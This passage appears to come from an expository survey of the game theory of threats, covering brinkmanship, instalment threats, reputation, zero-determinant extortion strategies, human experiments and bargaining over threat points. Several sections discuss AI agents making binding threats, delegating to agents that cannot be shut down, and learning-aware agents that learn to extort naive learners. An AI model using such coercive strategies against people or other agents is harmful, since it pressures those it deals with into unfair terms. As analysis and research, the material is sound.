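Dixit and colleagues apply the idea to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike and set no firm deadline for the Soviet Union to remove its missiles. The danger grew as ships kept sailing towards the blockade, anti-aircraft gunners fired at American reconnaissance planes, and a missile shot one down. Neither side's forces behaved as cautiously as their political leaders wanted.

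It is hard to tell how much the risk of war contributed to the Soviet withdrawal. Before Kennedy announced the blockade, the Soviet leadership had already decided not to let the crisis lead to war. By the third day after his announcement, it was willing to withdraw the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba, though it kept looking for a better deal. Kennedy's final offer combined a threat and a deadline of 12 to 24 hours with two concessions, the promise not to invade and a secret commitment to remove American missiles from Turkey.

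In a review of a book by Reiter, the political scientist Kristian Skrede Gleditsch reports that Reiter found essentially no historical cases in which brinkmanship led to successful coercion. This suggests that governments have seldom managed to create a risk that was controlled, visible and frightening enough to make an opponent give in, though it doesn't refute the arithmetic behind brinkmanship.

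### Splitting the threat into instalments

The threateners considered so far gain nothing by punishing a refusal. But if the target is paying in instalments, the threatener may punish one missed payment to protect the rest. *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (Schwarz and Sonin, 2004) shows that this kind of threat can be believable without any prior commitment.

Suppose that each side would lose 10 in a full disaster, and that the threatener can take a visible step that has a 2% chance of causing one. The threatener demands 0.05 a day. If both sides discount the future by 1% a day, the stream of payments is worth 5 today. The target saves 0.05 by skipping one payment. If the threatener responds by taking the step, the target has a 2% chance of losing 10 instead of making the remaining payments, which are worth about 5. The average loss is about 0.1, which is more than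 the 0.05 saved, so the target does better to pay.

The threatener also has a reason to take the step. If it lets a missed payment pass, the target expects to get away with it again and stops paying altogether. Taking the step costs the threatener 0.2 on average but gives it a 98% chance of keeping an income worth about 5. In general, if the future payments are worth B and each step causes disaster with chance r, punishing is worthwhile as long as

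(1 − r)B > rc, which gives r < B/(B + c).

With B = 5 and c = 10, the threatener would be willing to run a risk of up to one in three.

In Schwarz and Sonin's model, a threatener can extract almost everything the target would lose in the disaster if the steps are small enough. They argue that conventional weapons may therefore win more concessions than nuclear ones, which cannot deliver harm in small amounts. For the same reason, a manager who can only fire a worker has less power than one who can also impose small penalties.

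A historical example is d'Eon de Beaumont, a French diplomat in London who held secret letters about Louis XV's preparations to invade Britain. D'Eon threatened to publish them unless the French court granted money and permission to stay in England. Publishing the letters would have made d'Eon despised in both countries, so the court did not take the threat seriously. D'Eon then published a pamphlet with small extracts and vague hints, each of which might have led the English to try to steal the letters. The court gave in and granted d'Eon an allowance and permission to stay.

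The argument requires that the threatener always be able to do more harm. Schwarz and Sonin note that if it can do harm only a fixed number of times, the victim pays nothing. Suppose it can act ten times. After the tenth act it has no threat left, so carrying out that act would protect no future income, and the threat to do so is not believable. The ninth act would be worthwhile only if it made the threat of the tenth believable, so the threat of the ninth is not believable either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier act. A risky step avoids this problem because the threatener can repeat it until the disaster happens.

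Even with unlimited steps, payment is only one possible result. If the target expects the threatener to let missed payments go unpunished, and the threatener expects the target never to pay, neither has a reason to act differently. Schwarz and Sonin also describe equilibria in which the threatener occasionally takes a risky step because it would otherwise lose its credibility. The theory shows that instalments can make a costly threat believable, but not which of these expectations the parties will hold.

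Instalments also ease the blackmailer's other problem, the inability to commit to not coming back for more, which is central to Leppamaki's *Blackmail* (2025). A victim who pays a lump sum may get nothing for it, while one who pays daily gets a day's silence for each payment and can stop if the blackmailer breaks the bargain. In Shavell and Spier's model, a stream of payments works only if the threatener would benefit from carrying out the threat and the game has no last period. The threatener then holds off because it expects further payments. With Schwarz and Sonin's small steps, a stream of payments can also work when carrying out the threat would leave the threatener worse off.

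### What is different for AI agents

**Commitments written in code.** A program can come close to Schelling's "cross my heart". Alice could give her agent a rule to spend the $100 if Bob's business is still open on the first of the month, and the program would follow it even though spending the money would no longer help her. Bob could likewise give his agent no way to close the business. Code helps whichever side installs its rule first and can prove that it has.

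The main obstacle is that owners can override their agents. Once Bob has refused, Alice can save $100 by deleting the rule. Bob can likewise overrule his agent and leave the market if he believes that the advertisements are coming. In the blackmail example, the threatener's owner saves 10 by overriding the rule after a refusal, and the target's owner saves 8 by conceding to a threat that is certain to be carried out. Each side therefore has to show its code and also prove that its owner cannot intervene.

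Incomplete proof can favour either side. In the blackmail example, the target should concede if it thinks there is more than a one-in-five chance that the threatener's rule is real and final. The threatener should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-eleven chance that the target's refusal is real and final, so the target needs weaker evidence than the threatener does. With the $500 button described earlier, the threatener has to convince the target of only a one-in-ten chance that its rule is real and final, while the target has to convince the threatener of at least a two-in-three chance that its refusal is.

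Code can also help both sides by removing options. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a form of disarmament in which players take turns giving up possible moves, each checking the other's last step before taking its own. Two agents that can threaten each other might give up their threats this way, but the steps must be ordered so that neither agent ever gains by stopping halfway. A good outcome isn't always reachable, and working out whether it is can be computationally very hard. If the players can also rule out randomised strategies, however, then by a general result they can always reach cooperation. Conitzer and Oesterheld think ruling out such strategies is more natural for AI systems, which could commit to lines of code that block them. An agent that can threaten without being threatened has less reason to take part, since it would be giving up its only source of gain.

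**Inspectable decision rules.** An agent's claim to be committed is weak evidence, because a bluffing agent would make the same claim, and reading its decision rule would be better evidence. *Factors of extortion scenarios* reports an argument that if only one side can read the other, the side that cannot has the advantage. Suppose an AI system can predict a person who cannot predict it. The person can make a commitment that the system will recognise and have to adapt to, but the system cannot do the same in return, because the person would not recognise its commitment. This helps a human target as much as a human threatener, but only if the person really can keep the commitment, because an accurate predictor will also see when someone is going to give way.

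Inspecting an agent's code may not reveal whether it will carry out a threat, because the code on display may not be the code that makes the decision, and the owner may replace it later. Agents whose decisions come from a large language model (LLM) are even harder to inspect because no readable line of code specifies what they will do when a target refuses. Another agent would have to infer this from tests, and the tested agent might behave differently in the actual dispute.

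**Delegation to a new agent.** A software developer can build a delegate with whatever incentives are useful, whereas Schelling's motorist has to find an insurer whose incentives happen to suit the dispute. Alice could create an agent whose only goal is to run advertisements against Bob if he stays, and give it the $100. This agent would lose nothing it values by carrying out the threat, so there is no puzzle about why it would act. Delegation of this kind mainly helps the threatener, but a target can also delegate by putting its assets under the control of an agent with no authority to hand them over.

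The obstacle is the same as with a reachable third party. Bob has to believe that Alice can neither shut the new agent down nor take the money back. If that is true, she also can't correct the agent's mistakes. It might fail to notice that Bob has left and run the advertisements anyway. A precise trigger would reduce that risk, but it would also show Bob exactly how to avoid setting it off.

A threatener that can copy itself may lose little by risking one copy, which lowers c and makes its threat easier to believe. But it still loses any money or equipment that the copy uses, and its owner may have to answer for what the copy does.

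A target may benefit from dividing itself into several agents. Suppose it splits its assets among ten, so that a threatener can gain only 0.1 from each. If all ten retaliate when any one is harmed, the threatener might still lose 10 by carrying out a threat against one. The threat would then be worth making only if the chance of refusal were below 1/101, rather than 1/11. *Factors of extortion scenarios* raises this strategy but presents its effectiveness as uncertain. If the ten fail to act together, the threatener can target them one at a time. If it threatens them all at once, each may refuse in the hope that the others will give in, and those that do give in may be harmed anyway.

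Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that different people may use copies, or near copies, of the same software to act for them, so a threatener may also face a copy of itself. Its own dispositions are then evidence of how the target will respond. If it would refuse a threat like this one, the target probably would too. This helps the target if the shared software tends to refuse threats, and the threatener if the software tends to give in. The inference is weaker if the owners have given their copies different instructions, and in 2023 Conitzer and Oesterheld could cite only preliminary work on building learning agents that reason this way.

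## Repeated dealings: reputation, extortion and learning agents

In a single encounter, punishing a refusal just loses the threatener money, but it may be profitable if more encounters follow. In the blackmail example, carrying out the threat costs the threatener 10 and each concession gains it 1, so punishing is profitable only if it wins more than ten later concessions that the threatener would not otherwise have got. If the target refuses a threatener that is certain to follow through, it loses 10 instead of the 2 it would lose by conceding. The extra loss of 8 is worthwhile only if refusing prevents more than four later demands that would have cost 2 each.

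Punishing is worthwhile if it wins more than c/g later concessions, and refusing is worthwhile if it prevents more than (h − d)/d later demands. In the blackmail example, the target has the advantage because it has to prevent only five demands, while the threatener has to win eleven concessions. With the $500 button, the owner has the advantage. A single later concession of $1,000 more than repays her for pressing it, while a target that loses $10,000 rather than $1,000 has to prevent ten later demands. This assumes that the target can earn the money back, so that there is something left to demand. The target has to prevent fewer demands if the threat might not be carried out. If the threatener in the blackmail example follows through only half the time, the target loses 5 on average by refusing, which is 3 more than by conceding, so preventing two demands is enough.

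A threatener that faces many targets keeps every concession that its punishments win. A target that refuses bears the loss alone, but all the targets benefit if the threatener gives up, so each would rather that another target refused. If the same two agents keep meeting, the target keeps the whole benefit of its own refusals.

### The chain-store paradox

In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten described a chain store with branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If it does, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts both. Common sense suggests fighting the first few rivals to scare off the rest, but backward induction implies that the chain should never fight, for the same reason that threats failed when the threatener could do harm only ten times. In the last town, a price war is pointless because there are no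 rivals left to scare off. The same reasoning then rules out a price war in each earlier town, back to the first.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, and Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation and Reputation*, showed that fighting can be rational if the rivals don't know the chain's payoffs for certain. Suppose there is a small chance that the chain is "tough" and prefers to fight. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight early on, because sharing the market would show every later rival that it is not tough. Milgrom and Roberts were answering a view then common in debates about competition law, that such price wars cost the aggressor too much to be rational.

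The blackmail example shows that a small doubt about the threatener's type can have a large effect. Suppose one threatener meets 100 targets in turn, and each target knows everything that happened before. A tough threatener always carries out its threat when a target refuses. An ordinary threatener cares only about its payoffs and loses 10 each time it carries out a threat.

An ordinary threatener never punishes when eleven or fewer targets remain, including the current one, because at most ten later concessions could make up for what it loses by punishing. Only a tough threatener would punish at that stage, so a target concedes only if it thinks the chance that the threatener is tough is above d/h, or 20%.

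When twelve targets remain, an ordinary threatener would accept a loss of 10 to win the eleven later concessions. Suppose the targets put the chance that the threatener is tough at 4%. If ordinary threateners always punished refusals, a punishment would be no evidence of toughness, so the estimate would stay at 4% and the later targets would refuse. An ordinary threatener therefore punishes only some of the time, just often enough to raise the estimate of a target who sees a punishment to 20%. For the estimate to rise from 4% to 20%, the two kinds of threatener together must punish one refusal in five, which is exactly the risk at which a target becomes willing to concede. The estimate needed for a concession therefore falls from 20% to 4%, and it falls by another factor of five with every eleven further targets.

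| Targets remaining, including the current one | Chance of toughness above which the target concedes |
|---|---|
| 1 to 11 | 20% |
| 12 to 22 | 4% |
| 23 to 33 | 0.8% |
| 34 to 44 | 0.16% |
| 45 to 55 | 0.032% |

If the targets initially believe there is a 1% chance that the threatener is tough, the first 78 of the 100 pay; at 0.1%, the first 56 do. The threatener punishes none of them, because none refuses. Once few enough targets remain, one of them refuses, and an ordinary threatener usually backs down and gets nothing from then on.

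A target can use the same kind of doubt to build a reputation that makes its refusals believable, even when refusing would hurt it. In the blackmail example, a one-in-eleven chance of refusal is enough to deter the threatener, so a target that usually pays would like to pass for one that never does. When the same two agents meet repeatedly, both may have a reason to hold out early, and each loses 10 every time the target refuses and the threatener punishes it.

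Reputation only works if later parties can recognise an agent and learn what it did. An AI agent that can return under a new name avoids a reputation for giving in to threats, but it also cannot build one for punishing. If thousands of users run the same model, a copy that refuses a demand may protect the others from similar demands, while giving in may invite more.

### What theory says about iterated Chicken

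Linsefors ended her argument about blackmail by asking what the winning strategy would be in iterated Chicken, where the same players meet repeatedly. She considered running a tournament to find out. According to game theory, no strategy is best against every opponent, and equilibrium reasoning rules out very little.

Results known as folk theorems explain why. If players care enough about the future, almost any achievable pattern of average payoffs can be an equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least what it can guarantee itself. In the Chicken table given earlier, a player can guarantee itself −2 a round by yielding. The equilibria therefore include both players always yielding (0 each), the two taking turns to win (an average of −1/2 each), and one player winning every round (1 for the winner and −2 for the other).

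Tit for tat, which yields in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move, is a natural candidate because of its success in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An opponent that stands firm against it once gains 1. To return to mutual yielding, the opponent must then yield while tit for tat stands firm, and it loses 2 in that round. The opponent is therefore worse off for deviating if it values the next round more than half as much as the present one. Punishing doesn't hurt tit for tat, which gets 1 in that round if the offender yields.

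Mistakes are much more dangerous in Chicken than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, though. If two tit-for-tat players have been yielding and one stands firm by accident, they then take turns standing firm. If the player due to yield also stands firm by mistake, each keeps copying the other and they crash every round, at −10 each, until one yields by mistake. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, getting stuck in mutual defection lowers each player's payoff by only 1 a round compared with mutual cooperation.

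More forgiving strategies avoid this trap. *Generosity Pays in the Presence of Direct Reciprocity* (Martinez-Vaquero, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2012) studies strategies that remember one round, across all symmetric two-by-two games, including Chicken. It examines which populations of these strategies resist invasion by others, and its main finding is that generosity pays under direct reciprocity. This finding applies to evolving populations, however, and an agent stuck with one opponent that never yields can't do better than to yield.

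Linsefors might not have learned much more from a tournament. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, entered 195 strategies in thousands of computer tournaments and found none that did well in every kind. The winner depends on which other strategies enter, and there is no reason to expect this to be less true of Chicken.

### Extortion without a stated demand

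A player can also extort without ever announcing a threat, as Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered. They used the conventional Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Their extorter looks only at the previous round and cooperates with a probability that depends on what happened in it. If it chooses those probabilities correctly, the long-run average scores obey the rule

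(own score − P) = k × (opponent's score − P),

whatever the opponent does. The number k is the extortion factor. With k = 3, the extorter's surplus over mutual defection is always three times the opponent's.

The method works because, when both players condition on the last round, any weighted sum of their average scores is proportional to a determinant, a number computed from a square table of numbers. One column of that table depends only on the extorter's probabilities. The extorter picks them so that this column is a multiple of another, which makes the determinant zero and fixes the relation between the scores. Press and Dyson therefore call such strategies "zero-determinant strategies". Here is one for k = 3.

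| What happened in the last round | Chance that the extorter now cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Extorter cooperated, opponent defected | 1/2 |
| Extorter defected, opponent cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Suppose the opponent always cooperates. After a round of mutual cooperation, the extorter defects with probability 2/13. After defecting, it cooperates again with probability 7/26. Over a long game, it cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. Its average score is (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11, or about 3.73, and the opponent's is (7 × 3)/11, or about 1.91. Their surpluses over 1 are 2.73 and 0.91, a ratio of three to one.

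The opponent would get 3 from mutual cooperation, but this extorter doesn't offer it. If the opponent always defects, the two soon settle into mutual defection and the opponent scores 1. The opponent does best by cooperating in every round. Press and Dyson prove that remembering more gives a player no advantage in this game.

Greed has a limit, since a higher k leaves the opponent with less reason to cooperate.

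| Extortion factor k | Extorter's best score | Opponent's best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (tit for tat) | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 |
| No limit | 4.33 | 1.00 |

Press and Dyson distinguish two kinds of opponent. An "evolutionary" player adjusts its strategy to raise its own score without considering the extorter's reasons. In their simulations with k = 5, such a player improved its score in small steps and always ended up cooperating fully. A player with a "theory of mind" realises that the extorter might change its strategy, so it faces something like the ultimatum game, in which one side proposes a split and the other can reject it, leaving both worse off. Resisting hurts the extorter more than the player, because the extorter loses k points for every point the player gives up. But resistance achieves nothing if the extorter has fixed its strategy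 and won't reconsider it.

When two extorters meet, each insists on a surplus k times the other's. With k above 1, both conditions can hold only if both surpluses are zero, so each player scores P, which is 1 in this game. This is a serious weakness in an evolving population, where successful extorters increasingly meet one another. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) finds that zero-determinant strategies are evolutionarily unstable and evolve into less coercive ones. According to *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012), extortion has better prospects when extorters and their victims come from separate populations, such as a host species and the microbes living inside it. Extorters then never play each other.

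Extortion is easier in Chicken than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the outcome is worse when two extorters meet. An agent that stands firm in every round gets 1 and its opponent gets −2 if the opponent yields, and both get −10 if the opponent doesn't. Measured from the crash, the firm agent gains 11 for every 8 that its opponent gains, so always standing firm follows an extortion rule with k = 11/8. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an extorter has to cooperate some of the time to give its opponent a reason to cooperate. In Chicken, it never has to yield, because its opponent already does better by yielding than by crashing. But two agents that always stand firm lose 10 each in every round, whereas two extorters in the Prisoner's Dilemma only miss out on the gains from cooperation.

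### How people respond to extortion

People give in to extortion less than the theory suggests. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 students in Kiel and Hamburg each play 60 rounds against one of four computer programs, without telling them what kind of opponent they had. The payoffs were €0.50, €0.30, €0.10 and nothing. Two programs were extortionate, with k = 3 and k = 1.5. The other two were "generous" strategies, which also reward cooperation but let the opponent come out ahead whenever the two players do not cooperate fully. Against all four, a student would earn the most by always cooperating.

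Both extortionate programs beat their human opponents, as the mathematics guarantees over a long enough game. They still earned less than the generous ones.

| Program | Average earnings of the program per round |
|---|---|
| Strong extortion (k = 3) | €0.192 |
| Mild extortion (k = 1.5) | €0.208 |
| Mild generosity | €0.235 |
| Strong generosity | €0.237 |

If people had always cooperated, the strong extorter would have earned about €0.37 a round, nearly twice what it actually earned. It earned less because people cooperated in only 34.2% of rounds against extorters, but in 67.7% against generous programs. The gap widened as the game went on. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing an extorter never cooperated, compared with only one of the 30 facing a generous program.

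This refusal cost the students money. Hilbe and colleagues estimate that a student who cooperated 10% less often against the strong extorter lost €0.011 a round and reduced the program's earnings by €0.029. More than half the participants said afterwards that a wish for equality had affected their decisions. Slow learning may also have contributed, but it does not easily explain why people learned to cooperate with the generous programs and not with the extorters, since the programs were equally complicated and offered similar rewards for cooperating.

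People do not always resist extortion. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) found that extortion earned more than generosity, the reverse of the earlier result, in a much longer game where participants knew they were playing a computer. This fits Press and Dyson's argument, because there is less point in holding out against an opponent that cannot be shamed or persuaded. The resistance seen in earlier experiments may therefore be a poor guide to how people will treat AI agents that extort them.

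In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some participants could replace one of their partners. Of the 29 people with this power, 13 became extorters. They averaged 27.1 cents a round, against 22.1 cents for the other 16, and their partners earned only 16.1 cents. The threat of replacement, which the computer programs in the first experiment could not make, gave the partners a reason to keep cooperating.

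D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, had people play each other in several social dilemmas. Participants tried to extort in all of them but succeeded only where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, their attempts destroyed cooperation. In Chicken, one player standing firm while the other yields is an equilibrium even in a single round, which gives some reason to expect extortion to work better there than in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

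People may also want others to extort on their behalf. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* reports an experiment in which groups had to reach a target together and elected representatives to decide how much to contribute. Voters favoured representatives who contributed less themselves and got the other groups to contribute more. If owners choose AI agents in the same way, the agents may be more extortionate than their owners.

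### Learning agents that use force

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. DeepMind's *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), an early study of aggression between such agents, used a game called Gathering. Two agents move around a grid collecting apples, and each can fire a beam. Two hits remove the rival from the game for a set time. Firing earns no reward, so an agent benefits only by having the apples to itself while the rival is out. The researchers varied how quickly the apples grew back and how long a hit agent stayed out. Agents fired little when apples were plentiful, but became aggressive when apples were scarce and the beam could remove a rival for a long time.

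This was aggression but not coercion, because the agents gained directly by removing a rival and demanded nothing in return for not shooting. The game isn't Chicken either, because an agent under attack does better to shoot back than to put up with it. When both keep shooting, each gets some time alone with the apples.

Another game from this line of research, Cleanup, comes closer to a costly threat. Apples grow only if someone cleans a polluted river, and each agent would rather the others did the cleaning. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), which has language models write the agents' policies, uses a version in which an agent that fires a penalty beam loses 1 and its target loses 50. Suppose an agent threatened to fire the beam unless its target gave up one apple, worth 1 to each of them. The agent would gain on average if the target conceded more than half the time, and the target would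 do better to concede if its chance of being hit were above one in fifty. The agents have no way to state such a demand under the rules, so an agent could convey it only by punishing the other repeatedly until it learned what to avoid.

### Agents that shape each other's learning

"Opponent shaping" aims to teach a rival through its own learning process. A "naive" learner treats the other agents as a fixed part of its surroundings, while a learning-aware agent considers how its actions now will change their later behavior. One early method, LOLA (2018), predicts the opponent's next few learning steps and chooses its own update accordingly. Another, M-FOS (2022), treats the opponent's whole course of learning as one long game and learns to play it.

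In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) studied such agents in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1 from the table given earlier. A learning-aware agent paired with a naive learner learned to extort it, even when the learning-aware agent began by always defecting. The naive learner, in effect Press and Dyson's evolutionary player, learned to cooperate on unfair terms. LOLA agents behaved similarly if they looked 20 learning steps ahead. Two of them did badly together because each tried to extort the other.

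Meulemans and colleagues then took agents that had learned to extort naive learners and trained them against each other, and the agents became cooperative. Two extorters end in mutual defection when their strategies are fixed, but these agents could keep learning. An extortion strategy rewards the other player for cooperating more, so when both players can learn, both cooperate more and move away from extortion.

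Cooperation emerged reliably across 32 runs in groups that mixed learning-aware agents with naive learners. Groups made up only of learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection, because none of them could watch another agent learn and so discover that its own behaviour affected the other agent's.

The same team tried neural-network agents in a two-player version of Cleanup, where an agent can "zap" the other to freeze it temporarily. Agents trained with the team's method taught naive partners to zap less and to do more than their share of the cleaning. When these agents played each other, they zapped less and divided the cleaning more evenly than agents trained with earlier methods. This result comes from five runs.

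### From mutual extortion to cooperation

The 2024 study needed separate fast and slow learners. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, show that a single agent can be both. Their agent uses in-context learning, which means it adapts to what has happened so far in an episode without changing its weights (the internal numbers that training sets). Because it adapts to its opponent within an episode, it can be extorted. It can also learn to extort, through the changes that training makes to its weights between episodes.

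Each episode was a Prisoner's Dilemma of 100 rounds with the payoffs that Meulemans and colleagues had used. A learning agent played half its episodes against another learning agent and half against simple opponents. Each simple opponent had five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent was not told which kind of opponent it faced. Weis and colleagues trained agents with two methods, the standard A2C and Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI). PPI trains a network to predict how the game will continue and favours the moves that lead to better predicted results.

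With both methods, the agents came to cooperate with each other, averaged over ten runs. They ended in mutual defection instead when they trained only with other learning agents, or when they knew from the start of each episode whom they were facing. An agent that already knows its opponent has no need to infer what kind of agent it is facing, so it never becomes an adaptive player that others can shape.

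Weis and colleagues tested their explanation in steps. They first trained a PPI agent only against the simple opponents, and it learned to find the best reply to each within an episode. They then froze its weights and trained a new agent against it. The new PPI agent learned to extort and earned about 0.9 a round, while its A2C counterpart earned about 1.25. Mutual cooperation earns each agent 1 a round, so the A2C extorter did better than it would have by cooperating. The PPI extorter did slightly worse, although it still earned more than its opponent.

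In the last step, two of these extorters trained against each other. With PPI, each extorter's pressure made the other more cooperative within episodes, and further training reinforced the change until both cooperated. A2C led to cooperation less reliably. The A2C agents also moved towards cooperation at first, but in some of the five runs they later fell back into mutual defection, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

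Weis and colleagues suggest that their result may carry over to large language models, which also learn in context and train on very varied material. Their agents were small networks that could only cooperate or defect, so extending the result to language models is a large step. Others began to try opponent shaping on language models in 2025. A deployed model with fixed weights that adapts to whoever it is dealing with is in the same position as the frozen agent in Weis and colleagues' middle experiment, and an opponent that can train against it has ample opportunity to learn how to extort it.

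The result may not carry over to Chicken either. Crashes would make the learning period far more damaging, and learning also has a different effect. An extorter in the Prisoner's Dilemma rewards cooperation by cooperating more often itself, which leads two learners toward mutual cooperation, but an agent that always stands firm in Chicken teaches its opponent to yield without ever yielding in return. If one agent adapts faster than the other, it will probably learn to yield first, and the slower one then has no reason to change.

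## How the power to harm changes the terms of a bargain

An extorter that plays the same opponent many times can teach it to expect punishment. When two agents can negotiate, the power to harm can change the terms of a bargain even if neither agent ever uses it. Both sides know what would happen if the talks failed, and the side that would suffer more has a reason to accept worse terms.

### Splitting the gains from agreement

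Suppose two agents, A and B, can earn a total of S, but only if they agree how to share it. The threat point is the pair of payoffs, tA and tB, that they would get if bargaining failed and they carried out their threats. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains over the threat point.

The mathematician John Nash derived this rule in 1950 from four conditions. The agreement must be efficient, treat two parties in identical positions alike, and not depend on the units in which either side measures its payoffs. It must also stay the same if the parties lose access to other agreements they would not have chosen.

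If A and B can pay each other in money, their payoffs are "transferable", meaning that whatever one gives up, the other gains. The product is then largest when both gain equally over the threat point. There is S − tA − tB to gain in total, and A gets half of that on top of tA, which simplifies to

A's share = (S + tA − tB)/2.

If S is 10 and both get nothing when the talks fail, they split the money 5 and 5. (The product of their gains is then 25, while a 6 and 4 split gives 24.) Now suppose A can spend 1 to make B lose 4, so the threat point is −1 for A and −4 for B. Agreeing earns them 10 and avoids a combined loss of 5, for a total gain of 15. Each gets 7.5 more than at the threat point, which leaves A with 6.5 and B with 3.5. These numbers, and those in the arming example below, are invented to illustrate the formula.

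A gains 1.5 without spending anything or hurting anyone. In general, its share rises by (h − c)/2. A's own loss from carrying out the harm, c, still weakens its position, because B can point out that A would also lose if bargaining broke down. In this model, the threat therefore benefits the threatener whenever carrying it out would hurt the target more than the threatener.

This partly justifies the rule of thumb that extortion works well only if h/c is above 1, because money gives harm and cost a common unit. The owner of the $500 button, who could destroy a target's $10,000, would get half of the $9,500 difference, or $4,750. If pressing the button cost her $10,000, she would get nothing.

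Her earlier demand was for only $1,000, but she made it as a take-it-or-leave-it offer. A target that fully believes such an offer will pay almost any amount up to h. In a negotiation, the target can make counteroffers, and the formula gives it half the benefit of avoiding a breakdown.

If B thinks A would carry out its threat with probability p, A's share rises by p(h − c)/2, so at p = 0.5 A gets 5.75. In bargaining, even a small chance of harm increases A's share, whereas a take-it-or-leave-it demand fails if p is below d/h. If A cannot make its threat credible, p is zero and the split returns to 5 and 5.

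### Choosing a threat

The basic theory takes the threat point as given. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends the theory to situations where the parties can choose their threats. Each side first picks the action it will take if they fail to agree. Those two actions determine the threat point, and the parties then divide the surplus over it.

This is bargaining with "variable threats". *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) quotes a definition by the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, which requires that each player can commit to the retaliation it has chosen. The model therefore assumes a commitment that threateners usually struggle to make. This assumption is less demanding when the same parties bargain repeatedly, because they can enforce their threats in later rounds.

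Since A's share depends on tA − tB, A does best to choose the threat that makes this difference as large as possible, even if carrying it out would also hurt A, while B does best to make the difference as small as possible. Their choice of threats is therefore a zero-sum game, even when both agents badly want an agreement.

If B can also spend 1 to cost A 4, both make the threat. Each would then lose 5 in a breakdown, so they split the money 5 and 5 again. Either side would do worse by dropping its threat alone. If B did so, for example, it would get 3.5 instead of 5.

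### Paying for the power to harm

Acquiring the power to harm usually takes resources. In the table below, each side decides before the bargain whether to give up 1 unit to acquire it. The payoffs show what each side has left after the bargain, with A's first.

| | B unarmed | B armed |
|---|---|---|
| A unarmed | 5, 5 | 3.5, 5.5 |
| A armed | 5.5, 3.5 | 4, 4 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Arming raises an agent's payoff from 5 to 5.5 if its rival is unarmed, and from 3.5 to 4 if its rival is armed. Both agents therefore arm and get 4 each, although they would get 5 each if neither armed.

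The dilemma exists only because the power to harm costs less than the 1.5 it adds to its owner's share. At a price of 2, neither side would buy it. Even at a price of 1, neither would buy it if using it cost more than 2, or if better defences reduced the harm to less than 3. If coercion became cheaper, as Hammond and colleagues warn it could, the incentive to arm would be stronger.

Once two agents have acquired the power to harm each other, using it leads to a game like Chicken. The formula assumes that both accept the split it gives, but each might either accept an even split or insist on 6.5. If one insists and the other gives in, they finish with 5.5 and 2.5, after subtracting the 1 that each spent on arms. If both insist, their demands add up to 13 when only 10 is available, so the talks fail, both carry out their threats, and each ends at −6.

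| | B accepts an even split | B insists on 6.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts an even split | 4, 4 | 2.5, 5.5 |
| A insists on 6.5 | 5.5, 2.5 | −6, −6 |

An agent does best to arm if it expects its rival to arm, but to give way if it expects its rival to insist. In the mixed equilibrium, each agent insists 15% of the time, so about one bargain in 44 ends in mutual harm.

Both sides would avoid the loss from arming if they could agree to stay unarmed, but each would need a way to check that the other had complied. Once armed, they would need something like the step-by-step disarmament that Conitzer and Oesterheld describe, because an agent's payoff falls from 4 to 2.5 if it alone gives up its weapon.

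### The cooperative-competitive value

Kalai and Kalai give a simple formula for what each side should get in any two-player game with money payments. They call it the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value. It comes from splitting the game into two parts. In the cooperative part, the players act as a team, earn as much as they can and share it equally. In the competitive part, each tries to finish as far ahead of the other as possible. A player's coco value is

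half the largest total + half the lead it can secure over the other player.

With the weapon from the earlier example, A can secure a lead of 3 over B, because the threat point is −1 for A and −4 for B. A's coco value is 5 + 1.5 = 6.5, the same as before.

Kalai and Kalai illustrate the formula with two hot-dog vendors who each choose between an airport, where customers want 40 hot dogs a day, and a beach, where they want 100. If both pick the same place, they split its customers. The first vendor makes $1 on each hot dog and the second makes $2. The table shows their daily profits, with the first vendor's listed first.

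| | Second vendor at airport | Second vendor at beach |
|---|---|---|
| First vendor at airport | $20, $40 | $40, $200 |
| First vendor at beach | $100, $80 | $50, $100 |

The two vendors together earn the most, $240, if the first takes the airport and the second takes the beach. An equal split gives each $120. In the competitive part of the calculation, both go to the beach and the second vendor finishes $50 ahead, so half of that lead, $25, moves from the first vendor's share to the second's. The coco values are therefore $95 for the first vendor and $145 for the second. To reach them, the second vendor pays the first $55 a day to stay at the airport.

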